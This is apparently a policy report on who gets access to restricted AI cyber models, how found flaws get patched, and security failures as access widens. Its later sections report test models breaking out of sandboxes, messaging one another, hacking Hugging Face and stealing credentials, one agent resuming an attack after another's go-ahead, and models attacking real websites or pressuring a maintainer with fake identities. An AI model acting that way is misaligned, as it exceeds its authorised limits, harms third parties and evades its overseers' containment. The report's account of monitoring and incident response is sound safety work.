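ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, as the Commission confirmed on the 10th. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that negotiations took five months and that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), Anthropic had promised access three months earlier. ENISA still had no access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1.

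The EU's cybersecurity agency was evaluating the cyber capabilities and defences of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). The evaluation could help the agency advise the EU's 27 member states, but it does not give their ministries, power companies or banks access to the model.

By early December the public record on foreign recipients looked like this:

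| Recipient | What it was offered | What is known since | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Five Eyes governments | Vetting for GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | No list of those that joined | Axios |
| ENISA | Glasswing membership, June | Testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September | BDM |
| NATO | Mythos Preview, June | No public account of its use | SiliconANGLE |
| Organisations in seven countries and the EU | Partnerships with OpenAI, June | Names and terms not reported | Axios |

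The US government still has a role in deciding who gets access under Anthropic's newer admission rules. Since October the company has reviewed new applicants to its highest tier with US officials, so an allied power-grid operator that wants to test its systems at that level apparently needs approval from both. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military or intelligence customers, which could make it harder for some allied cyber agencies to qualify.

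### Whether the American framework limits sharing

Before officials finished the framework for reviewing new models, the *Financial Times* reported that it was meant partly to clarify who could have access, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). The White House has not said publicly whether the August text does so. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond. In October, Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments as an open question.

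Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 lets developers and officials choose trusted partners and sets no condition about nationality. They could therefore include an allied agency or leave out every foreign body without breaking the order.

ENISA's access in September shows that the framework did not stop all sharing with foreign public bodies. It is weaker evidence about unreleased models, because Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 three months before and the newer version was still closed to the agency. The order's 30-day review also happens before any trusted partner receives a covered model. Even a favoured ally would therefore normally get the model after the American government, though it could plan for the delay if it knew the rules.

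### How Washington might rank its allies

The United States once came close to publicly ranking countries with the diffusion rule, which divided the world into three groups for exports of advanced chips and model weights. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the first group as a small set of close allies that faced almost no restrictions. Most were in Western Europe and East Asia, according to the law firm Steptoe. The bottom group contained countries under American arms embargoes, and the middle group contained most of the world. In May 2025, before the main restrictions took effect, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule.

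A ranking of allies for access to cyber models could start from intelligence ties, which would favour the Five Eyes, as OpenAI did in April. These governments already have cleared staff and procedures for protecting one another's secrets, so Washington could show them the classified benchmark. But intelligence ties are a poor guide to where dangerous flaws are. New Zealand would come before Germany and Japan, even though German and Japanese companies make far more of the equipment other countries use. Intelligence agencies may also want to keep a newly found flaw secret for spying instead of having it fixed.

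Ranking by shared infrastructure would put the makers of widely used equipment and software first, wherever they are, so each place in the programme would protect more people, including Americans. Anthropic came close to this with its June expansion. However, an important organisation can still be untrustworthy, as US officials apparently feared in the South Korean case. A small country that faces constant attacks but exports little software would also have to wait.

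Under a third approach, any organisation in a friendly country could qualify by meeting published security standards. RUSI proposes basing these on familiar principles, such as giving people only the access they need and making that access expire. Applicants would know what to work towards, and Washington would find it harder to exclude an ally over an unrelated dispute. RUSI concedes that standards bodies work slowly, and suggests agreeing on a shared vocabulary and minimum disclosure rules first. Someone would also have to inspect the applicants, since a government could otherwise promise controls it did not have.

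The table applies each approach to three hypothetical applicants. All the entries are judgements.

| Applicant | Intelligence ties | Shared infrastructure | Security standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand cyber agency | Among the first | Late, because few foreign systems depend on it | As soon as it passes |
| German maker of industrial controllers | After the Five Eyes | Among the first | As soon as its staff and systems pass |
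| South Korean phone company with Chinese business links | After the Five Eyes | Early, because it serves millions of people | Only if it can keep the model away from those links |

The best arrangement would probably use security standards to decide who is eligible and shared infrastructure to decide who gets access first. Intelligence ties could still govern access to classified test results, where those ties matter most.

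Countries ranked low for access may turn to other suppliers. CSIS warned that the diffusion rule would push its middle group towards open-source models and make China the leading supplier. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, according to RUSI. Delay can have the same effect on closer allies. ENISA's negotiations lasted five months, and AISI estimated in July that leading open-weight models needed only four to seven months to match closed ones on cyber tasks.

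## From flaws found to systems repaired

An agency or utility that scans its software with a frontier model gets a list of possible flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) states that vulnerability reports "on their own, do not protect anyone". The agency or utility is no safer until people confirm the flaws, tell whoever can change the code, and write and install fixes.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

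A flaw in an open-source program usually goes through these steps:

1. A model searches the code and lists candidate flaws. This takes hours or days. Trail of Bits, a security firm that works with OpenAI, quotes a maintainer whose project learned of nine new vulnerabilities in four days.
2. A security engineer tries to reproduce each candidate, discards false alarms and duplicates, and judges how serious the rest are. Anthropic hired six outside firms for this and says that human review sets the pace of its whole programme.
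3. The finder reports the flaw privately to the program's maintainers.
4. The maintainers write, test and release a fix. In May 2026 Anthropic put the average at two weeks for a high- or critical-severity flaw. That was six weeks after Project Glasswing began, so the average probably leaves out the slowest repairs.
5. The finder publishes the details, by convention 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.
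6. Every organisation that uses the program installs the new version. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites a Verizon report on flaws that attackers were already known to exploit. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, and the median repair took 43 days.

Attackers can now use AI to write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). In March, the security firm Mandiant said patches were arriving an average of seven days after exploits.

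A timely fix can still disrupt an attacker's plans. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a Firefox flaw that GPT-5.5 found during safety tests. Mozilla patched it two days before the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest, and five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew.

### What Glasswing found and how much got fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mainly in the partners' own software. Anthropic did not say how each partner had confirmed its flaws or what share the partners had fixed.

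It did report results for a few partners. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's figure is more useful because it counts repairs.

Anthropic publishes fuller figures for its own search of open-source software. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 91% of these to be real, but only 62% to be high or critical. If partners relied on the model's ratings, their count of 10,000 would also include many less serious flaws.

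By 2 November, the search of open-source software had produced 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside firms had reviewed about one in six and confirmed 94% of the ones they reviewed. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, 629 of which (12%) had patches. It sent nearly two-thirds of these reports without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the raw findings. Thousands of confirmed findings remained unreported to maintainers. Some were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many others.

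The security technologist Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it (Schneier, 2026).

Anthropic partly addresses this with a public ledger. For each flaw, it posts a hash, a short code computed from the written details, and releases the details when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that Anthropic has not changed the details since posting it. But the hash can't show that a flaw is real before its details are released.

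Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the ledger about five months into the project and found 202 patched flaws, while Anthropic claimed 421. Among flaws with severity ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells tools for ranking vulnerabilities, but the gap fits what Anthropic's own reviewers found in May.

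Garrity is less convincing in doubting that most of the findings are real. Garrity argues from the ledger, which had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company also withdraws an entry when someone edits its details, which produces a new hash. According to the same page, Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws in November, mainly because many were duplicates of its other findings, so some maintainers had apparently received the same flaw twice.

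### Comparable figures from OpenAI

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is Patch the Planet, which it started in June with Trail of Bits. OpenAI funds the security researchers. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on each project, checks every finding by hand before reporting it, and writes fixes. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that maintainers had accepted 37 patches early in the programme, after work on 19 projects.

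The table compares it with Anthropic's open-source search. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the May figures.

| Programme | Date in 2026 | Projects | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source search | 22 May | 281 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | Openwall |
| Anthropic's open-source search | 2 November | 680 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | Anthropic |
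| Patch the Planet | Early November | 72 | 2,055 | 472 | 23% | Trail of Bits |

Patch the Planet's higher rate is probably partly due to the engineers who write the patches. But it may also be higher because its projects signed up for help, and because Trail of Bits counts "issues", which may include bugs that are not vulnerabilities. Even with the engineers' help, two-thirds of the issues had no written fix. Both programmes count a fix once the maintainers accept or release it, whether or not anyone has installed it.

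Companies repair their own code much faster because they don't have to wait for a volunteer in another organisation. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

OpenAI reports far bigger numbers for its own scanner, Codex Security. Between March and June, people marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the software automatically classed over 500,000 as fixed. The smaller number is more reliable, because a finding can disappear when a developer deletes the code for some other reason. OpenAI gave no breakdown by severity.

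### Volunteers and the 90-day rule

Many of the reports go to very small teams. Research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which OpenAI cites, found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of a year's new code. Many of these developers are volunteers.

Software maintainers were already short of time before Mythos Preview, partly because anyone can now ask a chatbot to look for bugs and send in whatever it produces. OpenAI's *Codex Security* says maintainers told the company that they had too many low-quality reports. Somebody has to read even a wrong report and try to reproduce the problem before rejecting it. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely overstretched, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

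The 90-day convention is supposed to balance the interests of maintainers and users. It gives maintainers time to write a fix while attackers remain unaware of the flaw, and the deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring it. Once a patch is out, users have 45 days to install it before the details of the flaw become public.

But the convention works less well when many reports arrive together. Anthropic has reported an average of seven or eight flaws per project. A lone volunteer who fixed them one at a time, at two weeks each, would need about 15 weeks, which is longer than the convention's 90 days (just under 13 weeks). Large projects have more people, but they also tend to get more reports.

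Anthropic now considers a flaw's severity and the maintainers' existing workload when deciding whom to contact. Pacing reports this way reduces the burden on volunteer maintainers, but others can find and exploit a flaw while it waits in Anthropic's queue. Garrity counted 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. A maintainer or another researcher may have found these flaws first, but an attacker with a similar model could also find flaws before Anthropic reports them.

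Sending a tested patch with a bug report saves maintainers more work than sending the report alone. One maintainer told Trail of Bits that its patches "only needed minor tweaks", while other AI-generated reports were usually right about the bug but wrong about the project's security model. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so they may be more favorable than average.

Money would also help. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, a small fraction of what it committed in credits for using its model. Partners can use the credits to write patches, but not to pay volunteers to review them.

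The large number of newly found flaws also affects the people who install patches. Security teams look up known flaws in CVE, a global catalogue that gives each one a number. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reports that AI tools are overwhelming the catalogue and reducing the quality of its data. If an entry is late or wrong, a bank may not realise it needs the patch.

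### The federal clearinghouse, Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 ordered a clearinghouse to bring some order to this. The text in the Federal Register gives it these tasks:

- coordinate scanning, so that organisations don't duplicate or disrupt one another's work
- discover vulnerabilities and confirm that they are real
- decide which repairs should come first, and coordinate the distribution of patches

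The Treasury secretary leads the work and consults the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The order allowed 30 days, until 2 July, to set up the clearinghouse.

In mid-July the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already taking in and ranking vulnerabilities. Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, CISA and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) instead describes it as jointly managed by Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon.

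Gold Eagle uses an existing system called VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. The institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE will receive reports and use AI to analyse and rank them. It will then pass them to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, whose staff may arrange disclosure with the software's makers.

Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive saw least value in the first two tasks. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, pointed out that researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, thought the concern about confirming flaws was a bit outdated, because organisations have become better at telling real flaws from false alarms. The experts were more supportive of having the government tell people which patches matter and what to do where they can't install one. That seems right,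 since intelligence agencies, unlike volunteer maintainers, know which industries foreign hackers are targeting.

Treasury's leading role drew the most criticism. It may have been chosen because large banks were among the first users of Mythos, but software makers and researchers already worked with CISA and the CERT Coordination Center. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA instead, and argued that the private sector was already doing the job well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have each launched a coordination project. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies in this market, so they have an interest in how much of the work the government does.

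The White House says Gold Eagle will use existing federal resources, with no 2027 funds requested specifically for it. Moussouris warned that the CERT Coordination Center lacks the analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. Section 2(e) of the order told OMB to look for grant money, but only for applicants developing AI to detect vulnerabilities, which is the step that least needs help.

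Companies, too, may hesitate to contribute. A cybersecurity lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting its flaws. The bank's lawyers might therefore prefer that it tell only the software's maker, which can fix the flaw anyway.

Success would also bring a security risk, because the more unfixed flaws VINCE holds, the more valuable it becomes to spies and criminals, who could break into one database instead of more than a thousand separate projects and companies. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reported in November that intruders had got into some systems at the Treasury's own financial crimes bureau. The article does not connect the incident with Gold Eagle, and the institute at Carnegie Mellon houses the database. Gold Eagle could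 make a theft less damaging by leaving working exploits with the people who wrote them and deleting technical details after a patch ships. The government has said very little about how it handles exploits or technical details.

As of early December, Treasury does not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received or how many led to repairs. In August, Moussouris had urged it to record a baseline, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

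### How fast federal agencies must patch

CISA can give civilian federal agencies deadlines for the last step, installation. Its directive of 10 June, BOD 26-04, has them ask four questions about each flaw:

- Can people reach the affected machine from the public internet?
- Can an attacker fully automate the attack?
- Would the attacker gain control of the system?
- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?

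If every answer is yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw. It must also check whether an intruder has already got in, because a patch won't remove one. Less dangerous flaws can wait longer, some until the next system upgrade. CISA (2026) also requires agencies to identify every machine they expose to the internet, since they can't patch machines they have forgotten about.

The aim is to shift effort from minor flaws to urgent ones. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be more common than that suggests. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them, CyberScoop reported. Agencies have until 7 December to comply, so it is too early for results.

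FedRAMP (2026) set the same date for cloud services to adopt matching rules, which should also cover the services agencies use to access AI models.

The deadlines depend on a patch being available. Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* notes that CISA's guidance does not address flaws without one. Agencies could face such flaws more often if overloaded maintainers miss the 90-day limit and finders publish the details anyway. An agency could then block access to the affected program or switch it off, but either step may interrupt a public service.

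### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI handled one set of discoveries differently, sharing a warning but withholding the models and methods. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, of 5 December, announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies found them while testing unreleased models, told the US government before the public, and named no algorithms. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

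Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. The US also briefed Britain's NCSC. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the NCSC confirmed the discovery was new and valid, said it concerned algorithms now in use, and also saw no immediate threat.

Withholding the method makes more sense here than it would for an ordinary bug. A maintainer needs the technical details to fix faulty code, but a company can replace an old algorithm with a post-quantum one without knowing how the attack works. And no single maintainer can issue a patch, because the same algorithm may be built into thousands of products.

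Because the names of the algorithms are secret, a hospital or bank can't tell which of its systems to convert first, and outside cryptographers can't check the companies' reassurance. Britain could offer official confirmation because the US government had briefed it. A government without such a briefing has to rely on what others announce.

Anthropic took the opposite course with separate work on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards, and published four papers on 30 November. NIST assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

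Replacing the algorithms that have undisclosed weaknesses will be slow, even for the companies that found them. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027, so they could still be using older cryptography well after the 90 days that software makers usually get to fix a bug.

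## Security failures and misuse when access widens

A restricted model is only useful if defenders use it, so Anthropic and OpenAI can't protect it the way they can protect an unpublished attack on cryptography, by telling very few people about it. Project Glasswing had about 200 member organisations after June, and OpenAI's Daybreak had about 2,000 in September. Each organisation has its own staff, contractors and networks, and a failure at any of them could expose the model.

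The companies lift the most restrictions for vetted users who do the riskiest work, so misuse of those accounts would do the most harm. For example, a thief who took over a Daybreak Red account would gain far more than one who took over an ordinary account, because OpenAI's specialised cyber models carry out most of the advanced attack requests that its general models refuse.

### Stolen and shared accounts

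OpenAI requires individuals to use physical keys, which make it hard to steal an account with a fake sign-in page but do little to stop a customer from sharing access on purpose. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI described a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that pass on requests from users in China and hide the requests' origin. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), also describes teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

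The usual safeguard is to look for odd patterns of use. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum and subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. OpenAI also compares suspicious activity with threat intelligence to find compromised accounts, but its April plan doesn't report how many it catches. Some resellers evidently avoid detection, since the NCSC partly blamed illegally resold access for this autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks.

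### The contractor who opened the way to Mythos Preview

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they belonged to a small group that communicated through a private Discord channel and guessed the model's web address.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also knew about Anthropic's past practices from an earlier leak at Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. The group had used Mythos Preview continuously since the launch and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story about two weeks later, but had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

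Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. According to The Next Web, the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of the access from the journalists, although it may have had earlier signs that it didn't mention.

The weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so better vetting of Glasswing's members would not have prevented this. Tighter technical limits might have prevented it. For example, OpenAI now accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved IP addresses. A similar restriction would make a guessed address much less useful to someone outside the contractor's network.

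The case also involved an insider, since the contractor's worker apparently had some legitimate access. OpenAI promises to guard against insiders by giving staff only the access they need, watching for unusual behaviour and keeping records that investigators can use. These measures are standard in banks and intelligence agencies, but the April plan offers no test results or outside audit to show how well they work at OpenAI.

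### Theft of a model

A company can close a hijacked account, but it can't recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The thief could run the copy without monitoring and train away its refusals. OpenAI plans to separate sensitive systems from one another, secure its hardware and software suppliers, and have outside organisations test its defences.

Events in July made those defences look weaker than the plan implied. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that models the company was testing gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The models were looking for help with their test, but a spy with similar skills might use such access to search for model weights. OpenAI has since tightened access to model weights and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

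### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the company's servers.

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of distillation on an industrial scale. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

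The agencies published little evidence that outsiders could check, and some of the dates are odd. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The discrepancy doesn't disprove the wider accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on every entry in the list.

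The advisory itself describes distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique. Developers widely use it to make smaller, cheaper models that keep much of a larger model's ability.

The practice is common, but that addresses only part of the complaint. The agencies mainly object that the companies got the answers by using resellers to evade regional blocks and by breaking the American companies' terms. Those terms are private contracts, so breaking them is not necessarily a crime.

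The danger for restricted cyber models is harder to judge. The skills the agencies name include coding, reasoning and agentic work, which all help with hacking, but not hacking itself. The agencies do say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, but Fable 5's safeguards should have kept many of the most dangerous answers out of the copied data. Vetting also helps, because a reseller would need an approved account to collect those answers from Mythos 5.

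The agencies recommend that AI companies watch for unusual traffic and share intelligence with one another, since a campaign can spread its requests over several suppliers. They also recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers so that the data is worth less. This could harm defenders, because a security team scanning thousands of files might look like a copier, and a subtly wrong answer about a flaw could hurt it more than a refusal would. The copiers are also prepared for such measures, since the advisory describes them switching automatically between suppliers when blocked and checking the quality of the answers they receive.

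### Approved users and confidential work

A customer can pass vetting and still be an unsuitable recipient. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that in the spring the White House learned that a foreign organisation with access to Mythos had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic described the organisation as a global telecom company and said Anthropic had revoked its access. Administration officials said they had threatened Anthropic with export controls, while the source said the company acted without any such threat. Neither side accused the recipient of attacking anyone. After losing access, the recipient still had whatever it had already learned from the model.

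AI companies depend on monitoring to detect approved users who carry out attacks. A penetration tester and a criminal may type the same request, so reviewers have to check the target, whether the customer is authorised to test it, and the account's earlier behaviour. This requires reviewing much of the customer's activity.

Customers have good reasons to object to that. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports, for example, that Hugging Face's investigators ran an open-weight model on the company's own computers, so the logs of the break-in never left its systems. Those logs included stolen credentials.

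The problem is much worse for intelligence agencies. Anthropic worked with them to test Mythos on highly sensitive government systems, and the model found vulnerabilities, an official told the Associated Press (KIRO 7, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). A record of such a test would show an attacker how to break into those systems. The government can't let ordinary company reviewers read it, and keeping a copy would make the company a more attractive target.

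OpenAI wants to preserve privacy "where appropriate" while still detecting misuse, which leaves the hard cases open. In practice there seem to be three ways to handle them:

- Company staff with security clearances review the work. They know the model best, but there are few of them, and they see only what the agency lets them see.
- Software checks the activity inside the customer's system and sends the company only an alert. This protects the contents, but the company can't easily tell a false alarm from a real attack.
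- The agency monitors its own staff. It has the necessary clearances, but no outsider would notice if the agency itself approved the misuse.

The third arrangement places the weakest check on some of the users most able to do harm. Adding the first or second would at least give someone outside the agency's chain of command a chance to object.

### How OpenAI's test models reached Hugging Face

A model can also cause harm when nobody is trying to misuse it. In July, OpenAI tested how well several models could exploit software. It reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no open internet access. OpenAI found that the harm came mainly from an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

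The models found weaknesses in an internal service that the sandboxes shared. They used the service to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant the models to work separately. Some then looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems. From 11 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform.

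The design of the test made this more likely. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Many agents already had the right answer but kept going because they wrongly inferred that the scoring system would also check how they had found it.

Some agents refused to join in. Another paused after noting that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised, but resumed when a second agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A refusal by one copy of a model is therefore weak protection if other copies can persuade it to proceed.

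OpenAI missed several chances to stop the models. One of its teams saw forbidden messages and internet access in late May. When the shared service broke down in early July, the managers who handled the failure did not understand why those signs mattered. The company finished rebuilding the service on 8 July, and the agents were back on the internet the same day.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company could tell an autonomous system was responsible, but not whose model it used. On 19 July, unusual use of credentials set off an alarm at OpenAI, and its investigators connected the two events the next day.

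Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, and later joined OpenAI's trusted access programme. OpenAI isolated its sandboxes more strictly and paused some training. It also began requiring automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they must pause the activity.

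OpenAI already had such monitors but had not run them on these tests. It calculates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI made its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour during the investigation. Still, an automated alert in early July would have been far more useful than one on 19 July.

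The company also found that adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. This is encouraging for ordinary customers but less so for vetted defenders, whose access is valuable because it removes some of the normal protections.

### Tests by Anthropic and the British government

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had also broken into real systems during tests. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) attributed the break-ins to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

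Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and identified four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

The false instructions explain only part of this behaviour. In a reassessment on 9 September, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, and Mythos 5 still attacked. The company noted that its models had stayed focused on their exercises, had not hidden any evidence and had sometimes tried to stop. It considered the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Customers with Red Team Access or Specialized Access do instruct it to attack, so that judgement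 doesn't apply to their use.

The closest parallel to a trusted partner losing control of a model comes from Britain's AISI, which ran 122 attempts at a test across seven models with internet access switched on and the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

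Agents had been breaking the rules since 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, which it credits more to human caution than to any technical barrier. A set-up error had made some tasks appear impossible by legitimate means, but agents also broke the rules in runs without the error.

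Anthropic has since built a filter that runs during tests. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A review of recent tests inside the company's own sandbox software found no case of a model breaking through to forbidden outside systems, but it did find that models had used configuration mistakes. A similar mistake by a customer could matter more if the customer's network holds real patient or payment records.

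### Anthropic's October report on real websites

Claude also misbehaved in work unrelated to hacking tests. On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind an access control or a fee, and evaded limits on its own browsing tool. Federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites involved. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and much less serious than that of the summer's break-ins.

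The company did not name the organisations, but a State Department official said a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of them, and the model did not get into its systems.

The model in Philadelphia was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that anyone can use. It sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Strict vetting for Mythos does not prevent this kind of mistake, which requires neither advanced hacking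 skill nor a malicious user.

| Incident in 2026 | When it began | Who noticed, and when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use Mythos Preview | 7 April | Bloomberg had reported it by 23 April | The Next Web, Fortune |
| Claude submits visa applications | May | Anthropic, late September | Curi and colleagues |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 19 July | OpenAI |
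| Claude sends a false police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, late September | Fortune, Curi and colleagues |
| Agents target people during AISI's test | 25 July | AISI, 28 July | AISI |

The forms took longest to discover, probably because submitting one looks like ordinary web browsing and would have been unlikely to trigger an alarm for stolen credentials or strange network traffic.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company also briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

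The administration's new AI task force then told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the damage. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders said. But Curi and colleagues noted that the leaders named no penalty or means of enforcement. Prompt notice would have helped the Philadelphia police, who had no other way of knowing that the tip came from a machine. A reporting rule can't speed up discovery, however, which took most of the time in this case.

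### What recipients have to do to contain an agent

Anthropic urged Glasswing members not to let Mythos Preview work unmonitored, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the model's safety documentation. Anthropic's own monitoring had found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. At that rate, an organisation whose agents produce a million responses could still see up to 100 such cases.

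The most specific advice comes from AISI, which addressed its lessons to other organisations that test models:

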